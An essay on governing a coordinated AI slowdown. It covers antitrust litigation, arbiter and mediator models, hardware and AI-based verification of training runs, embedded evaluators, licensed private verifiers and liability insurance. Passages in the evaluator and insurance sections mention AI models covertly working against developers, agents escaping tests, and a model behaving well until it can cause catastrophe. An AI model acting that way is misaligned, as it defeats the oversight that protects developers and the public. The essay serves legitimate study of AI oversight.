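Although the companies had signed nothing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's xAI) on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok nationwide. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they claim that the companies reached their agreement to slow down largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported the essay. They also allege that the coordination began to take shape with the employees' letter in July, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

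The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone, and that all of them may ask for regulation or even an exemption. They object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to the complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This objection closely resembles the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers. The plaintiffs do not dismiss the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety.

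Proving an agreement will be the plaintiffs' hardest task. Courts do not infer a conspiracy just because rivals watch one another and behave alike, and publicly praising an essay is a weak commitment. The companies made separate decisions to pause in 2026, which is their best defence. The subscribers may also struggle to show a loss, since Anthropic kept releasing new models after the essay. But if the case reaches discovery, records of the talks that Lehane described could matter more than anything the executives posted.

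In the latest reported dispute, SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which would move claims against it out of court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October, as Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company split off, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling does not settle whether the four companies agreed to anything. The same companies, along with Meta, also face the opposite complaint. Nonprofits asked a California state court on 12 November to freeze the development of advanced AI altogether, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*.

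## What powers an arbiter needs, and what makes one trusted

Suppose Congress passes an antitrust exemption and the leading developers agree to limit the computing power each may use in a single training run. A rival later accuses one of them of exceeding the limit, and the accused developer denies it. Several kinds of third party could step in, with very different powers.

### Five roles in one dispute

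| Role | What it can do about the disputed run | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Talks to each side privately and proposes terms, such as a month's pause | Either side can refuse |
| Verifier | Examines the training records and reports whether the run passed the limit | Others decide what happens next |
| Arbitrator | Rules on the breach and orders the penalty set out in the agreement | Binds only companies that signed |
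| Regulator | Demands the records, and fines the developer or stops the run | Needs a law, and has little power abroad |
| Owner | Controls the chips and the staff, and can end the run itself | Nobody outside checks the owner |

Only an arbitrator, a regulator or an owner is an arbiter in the full sense, because a developer can reject a mediator's proposal and a verifier's report has no consequences of its own. One body can hold several of these roles. An arbitrator that cannot verify, or hire someone who can, has to rule on whatever evidence the parties choose to present.

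The dispute may be over the agreement's meaning rather than the facts. The developer could admit how much computing it used and still deny a breach because it counts half of the run as exempt safety research. Anthropic's 14-day rule has an exemption of this kind. A verifier can measure the computing, but someone with authority to interpret the agreement has to decide whether the exemption applies.

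In a dispute about facts, the accused developer holds nearly all the evidence. An arbitrator who needed proof of a breach would often have to clear the developer, so an agreement might instead require the developer to prove that it complied. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies a similar rule to states. If the treaty's technical body cannot be confident that chips are not being used for prohibited training, the chips must be off, and inspectors check that they stay off. The draft mentions American slaughterhouses, which may not operate without government inspectors on site. Such a rule gives developers a reason to make their work easy to inspect, but it also penalizes an honest developer when the inspectors' instruments are too poor to confirm that it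 complied.

In 2018 the political scientist Allan Dafoe ranked possible third parties on a similar scale of powers, though he was thinking mainly of states. The weakest would only set safety standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance. A stronger body, like the World Trade Organization, would also check compliance, rule on breaches and authorise its members to impose sanctions. The next could enforce its own rulings, and the strongest would control the dangerous materials itself. Dafoe warned that all of these bodies, especially the last, need careful design to reassure powerful parties and to stay competent and well motivated.

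The World Trade Organization's approach would suit AI developers quite well. They can already punish a developer that cheats by racing too. An arbitrator could decide when they are entitled to do this, so that a misunderstanding would not set off a race.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the two-developer game, a developer whose rival paces gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. Suppose an arbiter penalises a racing developer with probability p and a pacing one with probability q, and the penalty reduces the developer's payoff by F. The expected payoff is then 3 − qF for pacing and 4 − pF for racing, so pacing is at least as good when (p − q)F ≥ 1.

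Racing also gains a developer 1 if its rival races (1 instead of 0), so the condition is the same in that case. A large enough penalty therefore makes pacing the better choice whatever the rival does, and the developers no longer need to trust each other. They need to trust the arbiter instead, and how much depends on its errors:

| Chance of penalising a cheat (p) | Chance of penalising an honest developer (q) | Smallest penalty that deters (F) | Honest developer's expected loss (qF) |
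|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.43 | 0.14 |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 6.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 6.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 20 | 4 |

Each developer's payoff is 2 higher under mutual pacing than under mutual racing. An honest developer would therefore join an agreement with the arbiter in the top row, where it loses 0.14 on average, but refuse one with the arbiter in the bottom row, where it loses 4. In general, its expected loss is q/(p − q), which is less than 2 only if the arbiter is more than 1.5 times as likely to penalise a cheat as an honest developer.

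The middle rows each improve on the bottom row by a tenth, either in catching cheats or in avoiding false accusations. Both improvements cut the necessary penalty to 6.67, but honest developers lose half as much with fewer false accusations as with better detection. An arbiter that wants companies to join voluntarily should therefore worry about false accusations at least as much as about missed breaches.

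An appeal can help. If the arbiter in the bottom row could impose a penalty only after two independent findings of breach, it would penalise 6.25% of cheats and 4% of honest developers. The penalty would have to rise to about 44, but an honest developer would lose only 1.8 on average, so joining would be barely worthwhile. Few real appeals would help this much, because two inspectors who rely on the same records will often make the same mistake.

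Penalties are also limited by what a company owns. If cheating gained ten times as much, every penalty in the table would have to be ten times as large. Deposits left with the arbitrator beforehand would make penalties easier to collect but would not raise that limit. The developers could also agree to divide each fine among the other signatories. Honest developers would then get back, on average, what they lost to false findings, but every developer would profit from accusing its rivals.

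### Rewards instead of penalties

An arbiter could instead pay a reward R to every developer that it does not find in breach. An honest developer would expect (1 − q)R and a cheat (1 − p)R, so the condition for pacing, (p − q)R ≥ 1, is almost the same as before. But different parties would bear the cost of the arbiter's errors. With p = 0.25 and q = 0.2, the reward has to be 20, so an honest developer expects 16 and a cheat 15. Every developer would want to join, but somebody would have to fund the rewards, and most of that money would not deter cheating.

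In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) compare sanctions and rewards in an evolutionary model of an AI race. The developers themselves apply both, by changing each other's speed. A safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one, but loses some of its own speed by doing so.

Sanctions usually worked better than rewards in the dilemma zone, where developers would all gain from safety but unsafe development spreads anyway. They could work even when they slowed the punisher as much as the target. A sanction severe enough to stop both developers favoured safety throughout the zone, because the unsafe developer could no longer win the prize. Rewards did better only when they slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient even more, for example when a developer gave up 1.5 units of speed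 to add 3 to a safe rival's. Developers that gave rewards never became common, since a safe developer did better by accepting rewards and giving none.

When the risk was low, effective sanctions suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited the developers, but rewards did not suppress it. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the level of risk is unknown, and that sanctions are better when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

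That advice does not apply well to pacing. The reward in the model is extra speed, and an arbiter that rewarded restraint by letting developers go faster would defeat its own purpose. The reward would have to be something else, such as money or government contracts. The case against sanctions also leaves out harm to the public. The model assumes that developers correctly judge whether a rival was safe, so it leaves out the false accusations that make penalties so harmful in the calculation above.

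### When a mediator is enough

An arbiter's power to impose a decision may sometimes add nothing. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) prove in *Mediation and Peace* that, in their model of war, a mediator who can only propose terms prevents conflict exactly as often as an arbitrator who can enforce them. If the model were applied to AI developers, the dispute might be over how to divide a fixed amount of training, and conflict would mean an open race.

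In the model, two sides dispute something worth 1, and conflict destroys part of it. Each side is either strong or weak, and only it knows which. For example, a strong side might be an AI developer with a much better unreleased system.

Suppose conflict destroys a fifth of the value, each side has a 40% chance of being strong, and a strong side wins three-quarters of what is left against a weak one. Evenly matched sides then expect 0.4 each from fighting, and a strong side facing a weak one expects 0.6. A strong side that does not know its opponent's strength expects 0.52, so it turns down an equal split, which would give it 0.5. If that split is the only offer, conflict breaks out whenever at least one side is strong, which is 64% of the time.

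An arbitrator can do much better by asking each side privately how strong it is. To deter weak sides from bluffing, the arbitrator must sometimes let the two sides fight when both claim to be strong. In the best scheme for these numbers, that happens in 62.5% of such cases. A strong side gets 57.5% of what is at stake against a weak one, and evenly matched sides that settle get half each. Conflict then breaks out only 10% of the time overall.

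A mediator cannot impose the 0.575, because a strong side that learned its opponent was weak would rather fight and expect 0.6. Instead, the mediator proposes 0.6 for the strong side three times out of four and an equal split the fourth time, which averages 0.575. The strong side accepts an equal split because the mediator also proposes one to some pairs of strong opponents. When it receives that offer, it thinks its opponent is as likely to be strong as weak, so it expects a half from fighting, no more than the offer gives it. Conflict again breaks out 10% of the time. If the two sides instead told each other the truth directly, conflict would break out at least about 13% of the time, because neither could hide its weakness.

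So the mediator does as well as the arbitrator by keeping secrets. To do this, the mediator must meet each side privately, favour neither, and be willing to let the talks fail. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, had already objected to such models, arguing that no real mediator who wanted peace would deliberately allow a conflict after learning enough to prevent it. Hörner and colleagues accept that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator cannot commit to walking away. An arbitrator who cannot commit does worse still, because no arbitration scheme would then attract both sides. A government that had publicly promised a slowdown might find it very hard to walk away.

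The equivalence also concerns only whether the parties accept a settlement, which ends the dispute. An agreement to pace can still fail after it is accepted if one developer secretly breaks it, and a mediator cannot deter that. The result is therefore a reason to think that developers could negotiate limits without a powerful arbiter, but not that they would keep to them.

It also suggests separating the mediator from the verifier. Developers might admit weakness to a mediator who will keep it secret. The verifier's job is to reveal hidden progress, which can let pacing survive longer lags. A company that expects the same person to do both jobs has reason to say very little.

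### Whose word the developers would believe

The mediator in that model knows only what the two sides tell it. A real mediator may know more, but then the two sides have to believe it. Kydd opens with two cases in which a third party tried to persuade one side that the other would fight. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had an envoy warn Argentina's leader that Britain would go to war over the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but the leader did not believe it. In 1999 Russian officials told the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

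Haig sympathised with Britain and Russia with Serbia, but Kydd argues that a neutral mediator would have had trouble too. A mediator who only wants to avoid a war has a reason to warn each side that the other will fight, whether or not it is true, because a frightened party concedes more. A party can believe such a warning only from a mediator who shares its interests and would have told it if no concession was necessary. If the bias is too strong, however, the mediator will play down real threats to prevent concessions. The two cases illustrate the argument but hardly test it, especially as NATO had been bombing Serbia for months.

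In *The Honest Broker*, Kydd (2005) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a problem closer to pacing. Each of two players may want to cooperate if it can trust the other, or may prefer to cheat, and neither is sure which is true of the other. A mediator who knows something about their past conduct tells each whether to trust the other. A mediator who favours one player would vouch for it even if it was likely to cheat, and one who cares only about cooperation would vouch for both. In a single encounter, the players can believe only a mediator who would rather see no cooperation than see either of them exploited.

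Kydd (2006), the published version, adds that the mediator must not find conflict too costly. This is a problem for AI because many of the strongest supporters of outside checks are the people who most fear a race. A third party with that fear has a reason to reassure each company about the others even after discovering a breach, to try to preserve the agreement. Developers should place more trust in a third party that would rather let the agreement collapse than let one company cheat the rest.

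A mediator that expects to deal with the same parties again has a reputation for honesty to protect, which can make up for a limited bias. This favours a permanent body over one the developers appoint for each dispute. But both of Kydd's arguments concern statements the listener cannot check, and a third party that can show its evidence needs less trust.

### Seeing what rivals hide from each other

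The evidence about a disputed training run is also what a developer most wants to keep from its competitors, because it shows how the developer trains its models and how good the next one will be. States with a similar problem mostly inspect each other. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that the parties did the inspecting themselves in 58 of 61 verification arrangements under two-party arms control agreements. In agreements among more states, nearly half of the arrangements used a treaty body or another outside organisation. The case for an outsider is stronger for companies, because mutual inspection would reveal trade secrets to a competitor and add to the antitrust risk.

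Companies planning a merger often use a *clean team*, a small group that sees both sides' confidential data and passes on only agreed summaries. It usually includes outside lawyers or consultants. A clean team could examine an accused developer's records in a secure room on the developer's premises and report only whether the run exceeded the limit. But its members would remember what they read, and some might later work for a rival. They might also miss important evidence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools.

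AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that human inspectors throughout a laboratory could still enforce detailed limits on research, without waiting for new technology. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since inspectors who can read plans and question staff don't have to learn everything from the chips. But inspectors with that much access also learn far more than whether the company kept to a limit.

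*Confidential computing* is meant to limit what the parties reveal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that the parties examine a program in advance, and the hardware then ensures that it runs faithfully and without leaks. Each party sends in encrypted data, which the program can read only inside a protected part of the computer called a *secure enclave*, and only the agreed result comes out. The chip also provides *attestation*, a cryptographic proof of what software it is running.

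The UK's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tested a procedure meant to keep a biology test hidden from Anthropic and a model hidden from the institute. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation ran in under two hours. The trial showed that the procedure worked, but it protected no real secrets because the test questions and the model, the old GPT-2, were public stand-ins.

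MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a safety test of a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported in August 2026. After both sides approved the code, AVERI's unused safety questions and Google's model weights entered an enclave at Google in encrypted form. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. It gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the public learned only that the method works.

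Testing a finished model does not show how its developer trained it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hardware that could confirm that a training run met agreed limits without revealing how much computing or data it used. Inspectors could also check that every public model matches a reported run, and a model with no match would point to a hidden run. That check would miss models a company keeps for its own use.

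In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the developer keeps its records and gives the verifier only a *hash* of each, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The verifier can later pick records at random and have a secure facility check them. If the developer had falsified 5% of its records, checking 60 of them would find at least one false record 95% of the time, provided the check made no mistakes. But checking records cannot reveal training on chips the verifier doesn't know about.

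The hardware has weaknesses too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) lists proving remotely which models and datasets an AI system contains as an open problem. Without such proof, an automated inspector may be examining the wrong models or data. In typical designs, the chip's manufacturer also decides which programs to approve. Google designs its own AI chips, so in a dispute about Google's training, Google would be vouching for the equipment used to check it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests it may be feasible to transfer this authority to a chosen verifier.

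### An AI model as the inspector

An ordinary program can add up the computing used in a training run, but it cannot easily determine whether half of the run was really safety research. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, suggest that an AI model could act as a trusted third party and answer such questions. In *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, Forethought expects that secure AI intermediaries would let rivals share information that is now too sensitive to bring to negotiations.

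The parties would agree on the model, its instructions, the data each may submit and the answers it may give. In the simplest example from Shumailov and colleagues, two people learn which of them is richer without revealing their wealth, because the model may answer only "first" or "second". Similarly, two developers could let a model read a disputed run's plans, code and internal messages but report only whether the run broke the agreement.

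The model must keep no memory of what it reads, information must enter and leave only as agreed, and the model must be honest and good enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues write that current technology meets these requirements only partly. The Nvidia H100 and H200 chips cannot by themselves guarantee that nothing remains in memory, so operators would need extra isolation and might have to switch the machines off and on between uses. The guarantees are also weaker than cryptography's mathematical proofs, because nobody can prove that a model will interpret a loosely worded question correctly.

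The model's weights generally have to be public for everyone to confirm which model is running. But a developer could then practise on a copy, rewording its own records until the model found no breach. That would lower p, perhaps by a lot. A secret model would be harder to game, but one of the competing developers might well have built it.

A one-word answer also makes false findings hard to correct. The accused developer cannot see what the model misunderstood, so it has little basis for an appeal, and an honest company may refuse to join if such mistakes are common. A fuller explanation would help the developer appeal but could reveal its secrets if rivals saw the explanation. One compromise is to give the explanation only to the developer and to a human clean team that hears the appeal, although the developer could learn from it how to avoid being caught next time.

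## Outside evaluators and licensed private verifiers

No inspector, human or machine, can check a training run until the developer gives it access. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting embedded evaluators work alongside their staff. Several American lawmakers prefer an *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private body that a government licenses to check whether developers meet outcomes the government has set. In the dispute over a training run, an embedded evaluator or an IVO would act as a verifier and could not impose a penalty itself.

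### Anthropic's evaluators

Amodei's September essay compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days later, explains that this access lets evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk to employees, which they couldn't do if they tested only the finished model.

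Since 15 October, six METR employees have had desks and company hardware at Anthropic, and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

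METR seems to have negotiated hard for those terms. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing anonymous sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic had softened its position. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

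Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR, the only one in the highest of three access tiers the company is setting up. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. The term "independent evaluator" therefore doesn't indicate how much access a group has or whether it can publish without approval.

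The comparison with banking is flawed because a bank's supervisors work for a government that can act on what they find. METR's team answers to METR and can inform the public, but no agency has to respond. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily, and no law requires it to keep METR or replace it with an equally independent evaluator. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators. Such a law would also have to specify who appoints and dismisses them, since a developer could otherwise comply by replacing a critic with a friendlier firm.

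Secrecy also limits how much these evaluators can help with pacing. An agreement to pace would restrict training and computing power, and Clubic reports that Anthropic treats details of both as trade secrets. METR could announce that Anthropic had stayed within a limit without giving the figure, but rivals would have to trust METR. The METR team works apart from its own colleagues, and the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Such a ban would protect secrets, but an evaluator who knows only one developer cannot easily tell whether its practices are unusually careless.

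### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI allowed a more limited outside review before Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. Both researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

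On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | That run only; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
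| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task Amodei gave to embedded evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord calls for an outside auditor but does not mention employee-level access, so OpenAI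 could honour it and still break Altman's promise.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves both the evaluators' team members and the staff they meet. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support much of its criticism. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that evidence is missing but not what it was.

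Employees also have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report about the attack on Hugging Face, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were fair, they could discourage former colleagues from speaking freely to the next evaluator. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more. METR has proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help if employees trusted that the interviews would stay private.

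Even with unrestricted access, an evaluator with six people will miss a good deal if the developer has thousands. The outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had two days on site at first and six days in total. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

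### Is METR independent?

The American Conservative claims that METR's funding ties it to Anthropic. It says METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR's funding comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. METR's statement does not rebut the magazine's charge, because a foundation is not an AI company. But the family connection would compromise METR only if Karnofsky could influence its grants, or if METR believed he could, and the magazine offers no evidence of either.

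METR has received other help from the companies. It said in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had given it non-public access and free computing to support its research. The free computing is worth money, but the access probably matters more, because an organisation that studies frontier models needs the goodwill of the few companies that make them, regardless of who funds it.

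METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence for it inadequate. This criticism is some evidence of METR's independence, though rejecting the conclusion would have been stronger evidence. Kydd's work on mediators suggests a subtler danger than money. If METR's staff regard Anthropic as the most careful frontier developer, they may hesitate to publish something that would help a less careful rival overtake it.

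Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, has a clearer conflict of interest. Clubic reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. But Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Accenture has also been helping its clients adopt Claude since 2025, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026).

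The American Conservative says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, but according to Anthropic's announcement, each company expects to invest at least that much in building capacity for such evaluations. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to about $200 million a year, while Accenture's revenue was $18.7 billion in a single quarter. The evaluation fee alone is therefore unlikely to sway Accenture, which may have more to lose if a damning report put clients off Claude.

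### A market in verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies, has proposed a more formal system with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They call it a *regulatory market*. It works as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, for example that a developer's agents must not attack outside systems.
2. It licenses several private organisations, which devise their own ways of checking for that outcome.
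3. Each developer hires one of them and pays its fees.
4. The organisation inspects the developer and decides whether it meets the standard.
5. The government supervises the private organisations and revokes the licence of any that is too lenient.

Licensed private verifiers are meant to address two weaknesses of ordinary regulation, which Weil (2026) describes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* before criticising the proposal. Officials understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Private verifiers could hire specialists and change their tests whenever the models changed, and competition would push them to find better methods.

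Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version. He points out that the drafters of legal thresholds based on a model's characteristics did not anticipate reasoning models, which get much of their ability from reinforcement learning after the first stage of training. He would therefore have verifiers oversee the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. That would suit pacing, because a developer could otherwise confine its fastest progress to a model it never released.

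A developer that joined Ball's system would have to meet a heightened standard of care. In return, it would be protected from *tort* liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, when customers misuse its models. For example, if a criminal used a certified company's model to commit fraud, the victims could sue the criminal but not the company. Civil rights and consumer protection claims would be unaffected. Joining would be voluntary, so the system would have to offer companies better terms than existing law to attract them. The private body could also pass safety information between developers, with less antitrust risk than if they exchanged it directly.

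Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, has turned the idea into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that the company that builds a system, its tester and the body that sets the standard should be separate. Fathom says it gets its funding from philanthropists and accepts no money from AI developers.

The legal protection is the most disputed part. Ball offers it to persuade developers to volunteer, but Weil argues that it weakens their incentive to be careful. A company that can be sued has reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, while a protected company has reason to take only those its certificate requires. Amodei also opposes granting protection in exchange for verification, although his company would benefit from it. Thezvi quotes him as writing, "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI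 companies from liability." A government that makes verification compulsory does not need to offer protection to persuade developers to take part.

### The laws and bills

Lawmakers have considered both voluntary and compulsory verification. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House in July 2026 and would make verification compulsory for the largest frontier developers.

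| Measure | What it does | Must developers use a verifier? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Licensed IVOs audit how the largest developers manage risk and report to federal overseers | Yes |
| Connecticut's 2026 AI law | Creates a pilot of several years with up to five approved IVOs, whose certificates help a company in court without fully shielding it | No |
| California's SB 813 | Lets developers earn a shield from tort liability by meeting the standards of an accredited private body | No |
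| Virginia's 2026 study law | Directs a state commission to study whether IVOs would work | No |

The fate of SB 813 is unclear. Weil wrote in July that it had failed in that year's session, but Gizmodo reported in September that it had become law.

The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* imposes no duties on developers, but it orders the commission to consider some of the right questions: whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what a verification system would cost and, if the commission recommends one, whether the state could run a licensing scheme. The report was due by 1 November 2026. Measurement is crucial because a government that cannot measure the outcome it wants cannot tell a strict verifier from a lenient one.

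### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Weil's main objection is that a developer that chooses and pays its verifier will look for a lenient one. Competition among verifiers then weakens the checks, as it did among credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities paid the agencies to rate them and could go elsewhere if they disliked a rating, so the agencies were under pressure to be generous.

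This can happen even if every verifier is honest. Suppose there are five, and each has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe developer. An unsafe developer assigned to one of them at random passes 20% of the time. If it can approach all five and hide its rejections, it gets at least one pass 67% of the time, assuming the verifiers' mistakes are independent. Requiring developers to disclose every verifier they approached would help, although they could still learn by reputation which one was easiest to satisfy.

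Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence. That threat works only if the government is likely enough to notice the leniency. If a licence is worth $100 million in future profits and leniency would bring in an extra $10 million, the verifier gains by being lenient unless its chance of losing the licence is more than one in ten. Frequent failures, such as agents escaping from tests, would expose a bad verifier fairly quickly. But a verifier that overlooks a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of catastrophe has a 97% chance of operating for 30 years without a catastrophe.

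Weil adds that a government with enough expertise to police the verifiers would hardly need them. This goes too far, because officials could check a sample of the verifiers' work, or have two verifiers examine the same developer and investigate when they disagreed. That takes some expertise, but much less than inspecting every developer all the time.

Assigning verifiers at random would deal more directly with developers shopping for lenient ones, because leniency would no longer attract customers. But better work would not attract them either, and competition on quality is part of the case for a market. Frequent reassignment would waste the months an inspector spends learning how a company works. Fixed terms of a few years would lose less of that knowledge, and the developer should not be able to end them early.

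Another option is to pool the fees, with each developer paying into a common fund that pays the verifiers. Anthropic says it would eventually like pooled or government money to fund embedded evaluation. But if developers still choose their verifiers and the fund pays for each job, a strict verifier still gets fewer jobs and loses income. METR's work at Anthropic shows the same difficulty, since METR funds the work itself but Anthropic chose METR. If fees are pooled, somebody other than the developer therefore also needs to assign the verifiers.

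### Weil's insurance alternative

Weil proposes that the law require AI developers to carry liability insurance and that insurers do the verifying. An insurer could hire the same experts as an IVO, but it would have to pay claims if it judged a developer too generously. Advocates of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories as a model. Its safety mark appears on billions of products, and it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this works because the manufacturers' customers are usually the people a faulty product would hurt, but many potential victims of an AI system never chose to use it.

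Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum coverage and make sure that insurers could pay claims, so it would not have to judge the models itself. Insurers would set premiums according to a developer's computing power, its safety tests and how its models are used, and a new frontier training run would trigger a new assessment. If a developer had a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage, the expected cost would be $200 million a year. Halving that chance with better containment would justify a premium about $100 million lower. Weil accepts that high premiums might force some companies to slow down, and regards this as a sign that the system is working. Insurance could therefore slow development somewhat, though a rich enough company could pay the premium and continue at the same speed.

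Catastrophic risk is the hardest problem. Suppose a developer also has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage, an expected cost of $500 million a year. An insurer that could pay out at most $100 billion before going bankrupt would expect to lose only $10 million a year. Its premium would reflect 2% of the expected cost, so the insurer would have little more reason to look for the danger than a hired auditor would.

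Weil acknowledges this and suggests several remedies. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. All frontier developers could share the cost of a disaster that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do, which would give each a financial interest in how careful the others were. Courts could impose punitive damages after near misses. He also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as stronger containment, make catastrophes less likely. That is plausible for escapes like the one in July, but less so for a model that behaves well until it can do enormous harm, because such a model might never produce a small claim.

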